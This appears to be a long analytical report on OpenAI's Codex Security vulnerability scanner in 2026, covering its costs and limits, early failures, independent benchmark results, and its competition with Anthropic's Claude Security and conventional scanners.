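|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.00 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $2.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.00 | $3.20 | $4.00 | $11.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, at its July price | $2.50 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $9.50 |

The July price of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's promotional discount, which would reduce the last total to $7.20, was due to end on 30 November, so the July price probably applies again. At that price, a team still using GPT-5.6 Sol could cut its bill by about 70% by switching to GPT-6.2 Sol if both models used the same number of tokens, though they probably would not. A member of Daybreak Blue would also lose the reduced refusals by switching.

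The estimate leaves out the fee for storing text in the cache. With GPT-6.2 Sol, storage costs $2.50 per million tokens for thirty minutes, which would add at most $1.25 if the client stored all the new input once.

The cost of a scan depends as much on its scope as on the model. If a scan of one pull request used 60,000 new input tokens, 900,000 cached tokens and 15,000 output tokens, it would cost $0.36 with GPT-6.2 Sol, and forty such scans a month would cost $14.40. A deep scan of the whole shop would cost from $11.20 for four runs to $112 for forty, excluding the cost of merging their results. With GPT-6.2 Astra, forty runs would cost $448.

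### Why a scan can exceed its cost limit

The `--max-cost` option stops a scan when its estimated cost exceeds a set dollar limit. The client then stops the main agent and its helpers, but requests already sent can still finish, and the provider charges for them. The client calculates the estimate during the scan from the tokens used so far and OpenAI's standard API prices.

Suppose the shop sets a limit of $5, and the estimate has reached $4.90 while the main agent and eight helpers are each waiting for an answer. If each answer costs $0.15, the scan ends at $6.25. A scan can therefore overshoot its limit by more when many agents run at once. The 31 July post mentions overruns of up to 46%, or a bill of $7.30 on a $5 limit, but this figure is second-hand too.

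The estimate can also differ from the invoice because it excludes fees and surcharges, such as the 10% OpenAI adds for processing data in a chosen region. For subscribers, the limit is still in dollars at API prices, so `--max-cost 5` does not correspond to a fixed share of a weekly allowance.

In a bulk scan, the limit applies separately to each attempt at each repository. If a company scans three hundred repositories with a $5 limit and allows three attempts at each, it has authorised about $4,500 of spending, plus any overruns. OpenAI warns teams in its guide to Daybreak's tools not to treat the limits as hard caps, so an engineer who needs a firm ceiling has to set one outside the CLI.

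### Time limits and partial results

By default, a deep scan can search for up to 96 hours, the longest period OpenAI allows. It ends sooner if it reaches one of its run limits or if three runs in a row fail with errors. At the deadline, the client stops any unfinished runs and merges the results of the finished ones into a report. Teams can set tighter limits, such as ten runs and 90 minutes. At the invented token counts above, ten runs with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $28.

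By December, `--max-time 15` set a fifteen-minute time limit for a standard scan, but the project's README, *Codex Security*, describes the limit as advisory. A CI job that must end on time still needs its own timeout.

If a deep scan passes its cost limit after merging the results of its finished runs, it returns a partial report with the completed findings and a list of candidates it hasn't yet validated. It produces this report without further requests to the model. An engineer can then validate the most worrying candidates one at a time, which should cost far less than another deep scan.

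A scan that reaches the limit before it has a report to return ends with an error and leaves behind any files it has already written. One early user whose scan stopped partway found "some useful signal" in these files. But someone has to read them by hand, because the export command accepts only completed, sealed results and the program skips unsealed scans when it matches findings.

### What went wrong in the first days

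The best-known complaints about cost come from the Hacker News thread in late July, just after OpenAI made the code public. A user named Quai lost about $13 when a scan reached the account's *rate limit*, a cap on how many tokens it may use per minute. The program retried for about a minute and then stopped. It displayed a message that it had kept partial output, but Quai could find no way to resume the scan from that output.

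Another reader, on a Pro plan, lost half of their weekly allowance scanning a small repository. The scan ran for nearly 53 minutes, but the CLI did not save it because the repository's HEAD, Git's marker for the commit currently in use, had changed. A developer can cause this by committing a change or switching branches. OpenAI presumably added the check so that a report would match the code it describes, but almost an hour is a long time for a developer to avoid committing anything.

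A third complaint was that $100 had bought no finished scan. The user had set the limit to $100, and the scan stopped early, leaving them unsure whether a full result would have cost $105 or $500. Sébastien's notes on the tool, *Codex Security*, instead say that the user spent more than $100 with `--max-cost` set and "saw the limit exceeded anyway". The limit apparently worked as intended.

The notes contain two similar mistakes. They attribute Quai's $13 to another reader's scan, which a safety flag stopped after 41 minutes. That scan had used a quarter of the other reader's weekly allowance. The notes also include a joke about using "5 years worth of Pro usage in 5 minutes" as if it were a real report. The person who made the joke went on to ask OpenAI for a credit of sixty months.

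Another reader reported losing more than $100 worth of tokens, at API prices, from a weekly allowance when a safety flag stopped a scan at 31 minutes. The reader did not pay an extra $100, but the figure shows how much model work a single failed scan can use.

These comments are good evidence that the faults existed, because three include the program's own log and OpenAI's staff accepted the complaints. But they don't reliably show how often scans failed, because people whose scans finished had less reason to post and, as Sébastien points out, much of the early feedback concerned a release that OpenAI had not yet announced.

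### What OpenAI has fixed

Michael D'Angelo, posting as dangelosaurus, agreed that a per-minute limit should not end a scan after a minute. He confirmed that users could not resume a failed scan and wrote that the tool still needed "proper retries and resume". He called the loss of half a week's allowance unacceptable and said OpenAI had to handle changing repositories and partial results much better. He invited both users to email him and told Quai he would help put things right, but did not announce a general refund for failed scans.

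OpenAI improved the progress display first. In July, the CLI could print "Running scan" and then nothing more for most of an hour. By 16 August, version 0.1.14 showed which phase a scan had reached and, when the scan finished, summarized its time, tokens and estimated cost.

OpenAI has also worked on retries. According to the August instructions, the program can retry after network failures and rate limits, but a rejected login stops the scan immediately. The instructions don't specify how long the program keeps trying, so it is unclear whether a scan would now get past the limit that stopped Quai's.

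Whether an interrupted scan can be resumed depends on the kind of scan. OpenAI's changelog for the plugin listed resumption of interrupted scans in June, a month before D'Angelo said the CLI lacked it, so the entry is not evidence that OpenAI fixed this later. According to OpenAI's Daybreak guide, the newer option to resume a deep scan is in the desktop workbench. In the terminal, a bulk campaign can continue with the repositories it has not finished. For a single scan, the August instructions offer `scans rerun`, which starts the scan over with the same settings, so the user pays for the work again.

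OpenAI's changelog and README list no fix for the scan that failed when HEAD changed. A developer can avoid the problem by scanning a linked Git *worktree* that nobody edits. A linked worktree is a second working folder for the same repository with its own HEAD, so the developer can keep committing in the original folder during the scan. According to the December README, linked worktrees share their scan history and saved findings if they use the same Codex Security state folder.

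## How well Codex Security finds real flaws

Codex Security has found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. But in two of three independent tests, it missed more than half of the known flaws. In the third, its score depended on how precisely a finding had to locate the flaw.

*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real, and *recall* is the share of real flaws that a scan reports. If the shop's code has ten vulnerabilities and a scan reports eight findings, six of them real, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing about the flaws that the scan missed.

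OpenAI's published totals are for its cloud service. The independent tests, from September and October 2026, used the workflow that runs on a user's own machine, so they are better evidence of how the CLI performs.

### OpenAI's own figures

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in beta customers' repositories over 30 days and produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. That is about one critical finding per 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding per 114. OpenAI presented the low rate of critical findings as a sign that the system finds serious problems while keeping noise down.

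The 0.07% rate OpenAI published doesn't show how well Codex Security finds real flaws, because it gives neither precision (the share of findings that are real) nor recall (the share of real flaws that are found). Suppose the commits contained 1,000 critical flaws and 700 of the 792 findings were real. Precision would be 88% and recall 70%. If the commits contained 5,000 critical flaws and only 400 of the findings were real, precision would be 51% and recall 8%. The published rate would be the same in both cases.

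OpenAI also claimed that, during the beta, false positive rates fell by more than 50% across all repositories, the rate of findings with overstated severity fell by more than 90%, and "noise" fell by 84% in one case. These claims concern precision, but OpenAI did not publish the starting figures. If the false positive rate halved, engineers would still have to dismiss 40% of findings if it started at 80%, but only 5% if it started at 10%.

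OpenAI's only recall figure is an older one, the 92% it claimed in October 2025 for Aardvark, which was running on GPT-5. The announcement doesn't give the number of repositories or flaws tested. Some of the flaws were planted, which may have made them easier to find than flaws programmers introduce by accident.

*OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* reports that OpenAI said it had helped fix more than 3,000 critical vulnerabilities by April. Build Fast with AI, a site for developers, gives the same number for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities together. The combined count is more plausible because the March beta had produced fewer than 800 critical findings in a month.

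On 22 June, OpenAI said Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits across more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The 70,000 are better evidence of real flaws, because a person looked at each of them. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the system decides that a flaw is gone, and a finding can disappear without a repair. OpenAI could make both numbers more useful by publishing how many findings its customers dismissed as false.

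None of these totals describes the CLI. The March figures predate its release by more than four months, and a later OpenAI guide attributes the 30 million commits to the cloud service. That service's totals are in commits because it works through connected repositories "commit by commit", according to OpenAI's help page, *Codex Security*.

### Flaws in open-source projects

A *CVE* is a public identifier for one vulnerability, and it lets outsiders check what a tool found. OpenAI wrote in March that its reports had led to fourteen CVEs, "with dual reporting on two", but its appendix lists sixteen. The fourteen may exclude the two that someone else also reported.

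The list has sixteen CVE identifiers but covers fewer projects. Seven of the identifiers are consecutive and appear to belong to one project, Thorium; The Hacker News (2026) attributes the first of the seven to it. OpenAI also said it had reported critical vulnerabilities to OpenSSH, libssh, PHP and Chromium, among other projects, but the appendix seems to include no CVEs for these four.

One of the listed flaws, CVE-2025-15467, was in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. An encrypted message can carry an initialisation vector, a value the recipient's software needs for decryption. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, so an oversized value could overwrite adjacent memory. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair, which rejects any value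 above the maximum length. The paper's OpenSSL cases come from the project's advisories and public issue records, so the evidence for this flaw does not depend on OpenAI's claims.

CVE-2025-32990 was in certtool, a certificate management program that comes with the GnuTLS encryption library. When reading a template file, certtool could write just past the end of the memory set aside for it. Cybersecurity News (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 8.2 out of 10. CVE-2025-64175, in the Git hosting software GOGS, let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. It resembles the invoice flaw more closely than the other two do because it involved a faulty access rule rather than a memory error.

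These cases show that Codex Security can find serious flaws in code that many people had already read. But OpenAI chose the examples, and they are all successes, so they don't show how often the tool fails.

In July, OpenAI reported results from a broader sample, its open-source programme, with 858 findings in 41 projects and 263 patches. Maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches (54%), and some of the others may still have been under review. Security researchers had worked on the findings and patches before maintainers saw them, so the acceptance rate reflects the researchers' work as well as the tool's output.

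On 7 March, Dave Aitel, whom OpenAI credits as a contributor to Aardvark, invited readers of the security mailing list Dailydave to add a realistic, exploitable flaw to a repository that Codex Security was monitoring. The flaw had to be one that a person could spot but the tool would not. He called the challenge a "reverse ctf" (capture the flag is a hacking contest). The archived thread contains only his invitation, so it provides no evidence of whether the tool misses such flaws.

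### A test on code changes

Yang and colleagues tested how well the local workflow reviews code changes before they are merged, as it would in CI. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 historical changes from nine large C, C++ or Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes introduced a known vulnerability. The agent received the change, its description and the surrounding code, but no hint about the vulnerability. It earned credit only if it correctly explained the vulnerability's cause. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the explanations, and the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

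The Codex Security plugin, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found 126 of the 265 flaws, or 47.5%. The same model at the same reasoning effort found 148, or 55.8%, when the researchers asked it directly in the general Codex CLI to look for security problems. This direct review also cost about a fifth as much. The plugin found nine flaws that the direct review missed, but it missed 31 that the direct review found, and in 21 of those 31 cases it reported nothing.

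The experiment helps separate the value of the skills OpenAI published from that of the model it did not publish. On this task, the model had higher recall without the skills. Changing the model made a much larger difference. GPT-6 Sol, also without the plugin, found 202 flaws, or 76.2%.

The skills may still be worth having for reasons other than recall. OpenAI says the product's goal is to reduce the work of sorting alerts by presenting problems with stronger evidence. A scanner that holds back doubtful findings will miss some real flaws. Techzine reports that customers of the cloud service can look for these in logs of suspected flaws that failed a sandbox test.

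Yang and colleagues did not measure precision, so it is unclear whether the plugin's caution also removed false alarms. The test setup also prevented the plugin from delegating work to other agents or running long builds and tests, which probably weakened validation. Each configuration reviewed each change only once.

### Tests on whole repositories

*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on full scans of web applications, which are closer to the online shop. The researchers all work for Snyk, whose SAST tool, Snyk Code, was in the comparison. They ran version 0.1.24 of Codex Security once on each of 20 open-source applications containing 108 known flaws. They had planted some of the flaws with help from AI models, including the three OpenAI models in the test.

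A finding had to name the right type of flaw. In most cases it also had to point to both the place where an attacker's data enters and the dangerous operation, each within two lines. The researchers then rescored the same findings with stricter and looser limits:

| Scanner | Exact line | Within two lines | Within ten lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 45 | 61 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 35 | 63 |
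| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 34 | 71 |
| Snyk Code | 85 | 89 | 89 |

Codex Security often reported the right function but the wrong line. In one application, it pointed to the first line of a function, but the operation that let an attacker run commands was six lines below. When any line in the right file counted as a match, Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol found 80 of the 108 flaws.

The true recall with Sol probably lies between 34 and 80. The two-line rule is too harsh a test of whether the scan noticed the flaw, because an engineer who opened the function would soon see the dangerous operation. But the file-level count may be too generous, since a finding can concern a different flaw in the same file. In the test by Yang and colleagues, 39% of the plugin's misses were cases where it reported the wrong problem in the right file.

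Snyk Code did better on the known flaws, but Codex Security found some that Snyk Code missed. AI tools in the study reported at least seven real vulnerabilities that neither the researchers' list nor Snyk Code's results included, and Codex Security reported all seven. The researchers reproduced each one in a running application. Snyk Code also found none of the three listed flaws that, like the invoice flaw, involved missing limits on what a user may access or change. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they support the advice to run both kinds of scanner.

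The study also gives more reliable cost figures than the second-hand reports from July. Its totals work out to about $37 per application with GPT-5.6 Sol and about $1 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna found more flaws under the two-line rule and Sol found more under the ten-line rule, so paying more for Sol improved detection only for teams that can accept imprecise locations.

In a third test, *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) checked which of 64 later-disclosed vulnerabilities each tool could find in an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. OpenAI's security-scan workflow, running on the older GPT-5.5, found 22, or 34%. The researchers, who work at IBM, found 33 with their own tool and a smaller OpenAI model. A finding counted if it named the right function in the right file, which is easier than explaining the cause. Every tool in the comparison missed the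 same 21 flaws.

Snyk and IBM each entered their own tool, so both had an interest in the result. Yang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, entered no scanner of their own, so their 47.5% is the most trustworthy of the three results, but it applies to systems code, not web applications. None of the three results comes close to the 92% that OpenAI claimed for Aardvark, though the tests used different code and scoring.

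### Why two scans of the same code disagree

A language model writes by choosing among possible next words, partly at random, so two scans can begin identically and then diverge. *Agentic Security* (2026) calculates that if a scan involves *L* such choices, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, the chance that two scans are identical is at most κᴸ. With 500 choices and a κ of 99%, that is less than 1%. Two scans can still reach the same finding by different routes, so their reports usually differ less than this suggests.

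Wu and colleagues measured the differences by scanning one version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times each with their own tool and OpenAI's workflow. Their tool reported between 125 and 147 findings per scan and 243 different findings in total, of which only 56 appeared in every scan. OpenAI's workflow showed substantially less overlap between scans. The researchers caution that the comparison is rough because the two tools report findings at different stages of their work. Still, the results are direct evidence that a single scan with OpenAI's workflow can leave out much of what further scans would report.

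Similar totals from run to run can make a scanner look more consistent than it is. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced 127 confirmed findings in one run and 115 in the next, but only 82 appeared in both.

A finding that recurs across repeated scans may be more likely to be real. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), an earlier benchmark from Snyk, ran each scan five times with AI models, though not with Codex Security. Of the known flaws that the models found at least once, 85% appeared in all five scans, compared with 14% of their other reports. But Snyk Code had already found the benchmark's known flaws, so they may have been unusually easy to find. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model, including Codex, detected known flaws consistently over three identical attempts.

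Suppose each scan has a 70% chance of detecting any given flaw. If the shop's June scan found 100 flaws and nobody fixed them, the July scan would miss about 30 of them. A manager who checked only how many of June's findings remained would see what looked like a 30% improvement. The July scan would also report about 30 flaws that the June scan had missed, so the total would stay near 100.

### Whether a scan should block a merge

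Mitch Ashley would let the tool decide on merges only if repeated scans agreed closely enough. OpenAI's published figures do not measure that agreement, but the Pillow test suggests that the tool does not yet meet his condition. So does OpenAI's warning that a finding can disappear while the flaw remains.

Consistency would not be enough, because a scanner that misses the invoice flaw every time is consistent. A team also needs to know how often the check would stop harmless changes, because harmless changes are far more common than dangerous ones.

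Suppose developers at the shop propose 1,000 changes, of which 10 contain a serious flaw. The check catches 70% of the flawed changes and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It stops 7 flawed changes and about 50 harmless ones, so only one block in eight is justified. Developers would soon distrust it. If one of them kept rerunning the check on a flawed change, the change would pass within three attempts about 66% of the time.

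The real rate of false blocks is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who also had the plugin review a repaired version of each of their 265 changes. It reported at least one problem in 54% of the repaired versions, so a check that blocked every change with a finding would have stopped these even though the known flaw was gone. Some of the reported problems may have been real, however, and the researchers did not apply a severity threshold.

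A team could reduce both kinds of error by scanning each change three times and blocking it only if at least two scans report the same serious flaw. With the invented rates above, and if the scans fail independently, the check would catch 78% of the flawed changes and block 0.7% of the harmless ones. About half of the blocked changes would be flawed. The real improvement would be smaller because the scans are only partly independent. Scanning three times would also triple the cost.

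Before making the check compulsory, the shop's engineers could test it on twenty old changes that introduced flaws they later fixed and a hundred that caused no trouble. They could scan each change several times at the severity threshold they plan to use. They can learn how many findings are false from an advisory period, but they need known flaws to measure how many the scan misses.

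## The contest with Claude Security and established scanners

Six days before OpenAI's code became public, Anthropic released a plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code, that scans code for vulnerabilities. The Next Web called OpenAI's release "a direct shot at Anthropic". Each company now offers a local tool and a cloud service for much the same job, and both compete with firms such as Snyk that already sold code scanners.

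### From Claude Code Security to Claude Security

Anthropic began with Claude Code Security, a limited preview launched in February 2026 in the web version of Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code scans, verifies, and patches code vulnerabilities*, the system re-examined each finding before showing it, and a person had to approve every fix.

On 30 April, Anthropic shortened the name to Claude Security and opened a public beta for customers of Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. Scans ran on Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's most powerful generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) reports that hundreds of organisations had tested the preview and wanted regular coverage instead of one-off audits, so the company added scheduled scans. Anthropic also promised access "soon" for the Team and Max plans, but in late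 October the cloud service was still only for Enterprise customers.

Other customers got the plugin, which *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* dates to 22 July. The plugin uses whichever Claude models the user's account already includes.

On 21 August, Anthropic moved the cloud service's scans to Claude Mythos 5, a model it otherwise reserved for selected organisations. Anthropic (2026) said on X that the model "runs behind the scan and returns findings only". Enterprise customers can therefore use Mythos for scans but can't give it other instructions, such as to attack someone else's website.

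The latest large update to Claude Security came on 21 October. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes continuous scanning, an editable threat model and automatic tracking of fixes. If a repaired flaw returns, the service reopens the old finding. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) reported on 2 December that Claude Security could also check pull requests through GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service.

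### How Claude Security scans code

A team using the cloud service groups up to eight repositories into a project. Claude reads the code, writes a threat model and runs a deep first scan. It then scans new commits according to their risk and complexity rather than on a fixed schedule. Because one project can span several repositories, Claude could notice that the shop's website checks who owns an invoice but its separate billing service does not. OpenAI's bulk scan reviews each repository separately and could miss this.

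The two companies would probably rate the shop's original invoice flaw differently. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* reserves "critical" for flaws that anyone can exploit without logging in and that let an attacker both read and change data. The invoice flaw requires a customer account and only exposes data, so it would be "high". OpenAI's published skill lists easily exploited flaws of this kind as examples of "critical". Comparing the products' counts of critical findings would therefore be misleading, and a team that switched products would have to reconsider any severity threshold in its CI system.

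According to gmagazine, version 0.10.0 of the plugin divides a repository into components and has one agent write a threat model for each. Other agents then search each component for four groups of flaws: injection and other unsafe input, authentication and access, memory errors, and problems with cryptography or secrets. Except at the lowest effort setting, the plugin also searches for anything the first round did not cover.

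Each suspected flaw then goes to three verifiers. One checks whether an attacker can reach the code, another assesses what harm would follow, and the third checks whether an existing defence prevents the attack. The plugin keeps the finding if at least two vote that it is real. A unanimous vote allows high confidence, while a split vote limits it to medium. A Python script counts the votes, so the model cannot misreport the result.

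If each verifier accepted 20% of false alarms and 90% of real flaws, and their mistakes were independent, the panel would accept about 10% of false alarms and 97% of real flaws. The actual benefit is probably smaller, because the verifiers normally use the same model and can misread the code in the same way.

Asking each verifier a separate question can also lead the panel to keep a false finding. The shop's cancellation route is safe because of a protective filter in the `orders` helper. But any customer can reach the route, and cancelling strangers' orders would do real harm, so the first two verifiers might outvote the third even if it found the filter. In version 0.10.0, the scan's agents could only read files, so they could not test the finding by trying to cancel an order. Codex Security tries to validate findings with a working test where practical, which would have helped here.

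The companies handle patches in much the same way. Anthropic's plugin drafts a patch in a scratch copy of the repository, and a second agent reviews it and runs the project's tests if it can. The reviewer must be confident that the patch fixes the finding, adds no new vulnerability and doesn't otherwise change the program's behaviour. If it isn't, the user gets no patch, only a note explaining why.

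### Anthropic's reported results

Anthropic reported in October that thousands of organisations had found more than a million vulnerabilities with Claude Security since April, according to *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The article notes that nobody has checked this figure independently. Like OpenAI's totals, the figure does not show how many findings were false or how many flaws the scans missed.

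Anthropic's *Claude Security* also cites more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in widely used open-source software. Some had survived decades of expert review. The models may do less for an ordinary customer running an automatic scan than they did for these specialist researchers.

Better evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla shipped 271 additional fixes, more than twenty times its monthly average, in its April release after using Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers had to judge those problems worth fixing. But they used the model months before Claude Security did, so the result does not measure the product.

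A stronger model can also be expensive. Chang (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos finds far more vulnerabilities but drives sharply higher scanning costs* that Mythos found about five times as many critical vulnerabilities as existing scanners in early company trials, but that the token bills forced some companies to rethink their budgets and where they used Mythos.

### The two products in late 2026

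The first two columns cover the local tools, and the last two cover the cloud services.

| | Codex Security CLI and plugin | Claude Security plugin | Codex Security cloud service | Claude Security cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | CLI, SDK, plugin and skills | Plugin source | Not the service | Not the service |
| Who may run it | OpenAI users with access, or customers of another supported provider | Users with a paid Claude plan, API access or a supported provider | Eligible ChatGPT Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers | Claude Enterprise customers with premium seats |
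| Models | OpenAI's by default, with others available | Claude models in the user's account | OpenAI's | Claude Mythos, with other models for simpler tasks |
| Where it runs | User's machine or CI | User's machine or GitHub Actions | OpenAI's cloud | Anthropic's cloud |
| When it scans | On command, before a commit or in CI | On command, on pull requests or on a schedule | At setup, then on new commits | At setup, then on new commits |
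| Charges | Plan allowance or tokens | Plan allowance or tokens | Tokens, after opting in | Tokens, with no platform fee |
| Who approves patches | The user's team | The user's team | The customer's team | The customer's team |

*OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* drew a sharper contrast in the summer, describing OpenAI's tool as one for periodic scans of whole organisations and Anthropic's as a closed tool that checks code at the moment of a commit. But anyone can read the Claude plugin's source, and OpenAI's tool can also scan before a commit. *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* described its commit hook as early as 2 August.

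The contrast in timing has since partly reversed. In its current plugin documentation, Anthropic tells users to commit their edits before scanning a set of changes. The Codex Security CLI can scan uncommitted edits, so it is better suited to checks before a commit. Anthropic's change scan is more useful just before a merge.

The local tools differ more in their choice of models. A team can run OpenAI's workflow on models from several companies, including Anthropic. The Claude plugin uses Claude even when it runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform. Neither local tool gives an ordinary user the model behind Anthropic's cloud scans.

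The choice between the cloud services may depend on where a company keeps its code. OpenAI's connects to GitHub, while Anthropic's also accepts GitLab, Bitbucket and other Git servers reachable over the internet. Anthropic does not offer zero data retention (a promise not to store customers' data) for its cloud service and directs customers who need this to the plugin. Its terms also limit the cloud service to code that the customer owns and has the rights to scan, so a researcher looking for flaws in someone else's open-source library would need another tool.

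Both companies' tools can review pull requests on GitHub. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes security reviews that run automatically or when a developer requests one in a comment. Anthropic's GitHub Actions job posts a review with suggested fixes and can block the merge. By default, Anthropic's job fails any pull request from an outsider's fork, while OpenAI's CI examples skip the scan for those pull requests. With either tool, an open-source maintainer therefore has to arrange another review for outsiders' changes.

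### The land-grab argument

The Next Web called the release a land grab, arguing that "the real move is distribution" and that OpenAI is giving away the client to reach Codex's five million weekly users. The article named Snyk, Semgrep, Veracode and GitHub's own repair features as targets, and said OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were competing for the same budget.

The likely business case is that the free client leads to paid scans. A developer tries it, then adds it to CI, where every pull request can start a paid scan. At the hypothetical token counts used earlier, each scan costs $0.36, so a company with three hundred repositories and forty pull requests a month in each would spend $4,320 a month. If the scans seemed good enough, its managers might stop paying for another scanner. The team would also build up a history of findings and dismissed false alarms, which would make it less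 convenient to leave.

The free licence, the CI features and the charges for model use are facts. In *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path*, Mitch Ashley of the Futurum Group also pointed out that the free client ends up in customers' CI settings and commit hooks. The claim that OpenAI published the code to win this business is an inference, and The Next Web quoted no OpenAI employee or document to support it. It is also a guess that many Codex users will run security scans, or that companies will then cancel other products.

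### Testing it against the evidence

Evidence that people have adopted the CLI is thin. The Hacker News thread's 560 points reflect curiosity, and the five million figure counts Codex users, who may not use its security tools. OpenAI's large scanning totals come from the cloud service. Anthropic's plugin listing, *Claude Security*, shows 8,580 installs, and some of those users may never have finished a scan. That number is undated and concerns a different company's tool, but it suggests that a popular coding agent does not automatically bring many users to its security plugin.

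Pricing fits the argument better. Anthropic charges for tokens without a platform fee, and until 31 December it is giving eligible Enterprise customers up to $25,000 a month in credits for two months. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits. Companies often subsidise a new product to win customers before their rivals do. But OpenAI also lets people run its workflow on other companies' models, and it may earn nothing from those scans. If it were determined to turn every free user into a paying one, it would probably not have added that option within three weeks. OpenAI may lose little revenue, though, if most people keep the default model.

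OpenAI's expansion of its cloud service in September is stronger evidence of a commercial plan. With the "always-on" reviews that Daws described, customers no longer have to remember to start a scan, and OpenAI can charge for a review whenever the code changes. Users of the free client also have a reason to switch to the cloud service, because it includes Daybreak Blue, which they otherwise have to apply for separately.

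The order of events gives less support to The Next Web's argument. OpenAI was already promoting the idea of a cloud service that watches repositories in October 2025, nine months before it published the client. The free client may attract customers to the service, but OpenAI did not need it to start that business. By late November, OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* listed remote scans alongside the local tools, under yet another name, Daybreak Defense Factory. The company seems to want a product for each way a team might work.

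AI companies partner with established security firms as well as competing with them. In April, Anthropic said that CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz were building Opus 4.7 into their products. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised that Mythos would also come to partners' tools. OpenAI has its own partner network, which also includes CrowdStrike. Through these partnerships, an AI company can earn money from security firms' customers even if they don't buy its own scanner.

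However, most of these partners are better known for protecting computers, networks and cloud systems than for scanning source code. Snyk, Semgrep and Veracode are not on Anthropic's April list. The partnerships therefore don't rule out a narrower land grab in application security, the market The Next Web was writing about. Microsoft owns GitHub, has its own cybersecurity model and is also one of Anthropic's partners.

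Established vendors have responded partly by adding AI to their products. *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path* reports that security platforms increasingly use AI to assess findings, write fixes and check that the fixes work. Snyk's own researchers have also published comparisons with AI scanners, including the test in which Snyk Code found more of the known flaws than Codex Security. Customers have reason to keep a conventional scanner, both because of that result and because Anthropic and OpenAI advise running their tools alongside SAST.

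For scanner vendors, the revenue most at risk may be what companies pay for help with findings after a scan. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's plugins can take another scanner's alerts, check which are valid and draft patches. A company could keep a cheap, predictable SAST tool for detection and pay an AI company to check and fix the findings. That would hurt a vendor whose expensive features mainly sort and repair findings, even if its customers kept using its scanner.

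On this evidence, "land grab" fairly describes the commercial opportunity, but nobody has shown that OpenAI has won much of the market. Figures for repeat use of the CLI, or for customers who replaced another scanner, would be a better test of that than the size of Codex's audience.

### Other reasons to publish the code

Michael D'Angelo's team consulted hundreds of engineering and security groups about what to build, and customer demand explains much of the product. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* quotes NETGEAR, a maker of networking equipment, praising the depth and clarity of the scanner's findings. Among Anthropic's customers, Nathan Hunstad, director of security at Vanta, said the results matched his team's priorities once the team had written its own risk policy into the threat model.

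The companies chose which customers to quote, so these comments are weak evidence of typical results, but they show that some security teams want such tools. OpenAI could have met that demand by selling a closed client, so demand does not explain why it gave away the code. Security teams have a particular reason to prefer public code, because the program reads their source files and runs with their permissions.

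A simpler explanation for the open-source licence is that Promptfoo's team was used to developing in public before OpenAI bought the company. The team might well have chosen the licence without planning to take customers from Snyk. But OpenAI still had to approve the release, and its managers may have had commercial reasons for doing so.

Competition with Anthropic could have affected the timing, but a six-day gap is weak evidence of that. OpenAI already had a working plugin by June, and software of this size takes longer than a week to build.

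These explanations can all be true. OpenAI can only take customers from another scanner if people want what it offers, and an open-source tradition can be good for business. The company's later choices will be more informative. The land-grab explanation would become more convincing if OpenAI dropped support for rival models or kept important new features for the paid cloud service.

### Selling the cure for AI's own risks

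The Next Web's sharpest criticism was that OpenAI is "selling the cure for the kind of problem its own boom helps create". AI agents now write so much code that people struggle to review it, and AI models make attacks cheaper. The article cited the Hugging Face break-in and a tool in the Codex ecosystem that secretly stole developers' access tokens.

Anthropic is open to the same charge, because it sells both a coding agent and a scanner and has described the danger that makes the scanner attractive. When it launched the beta in April, it warned that the next generation of models would be especially good at exploiting software flaws on their own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models", including in sophisticated cyberattacks.

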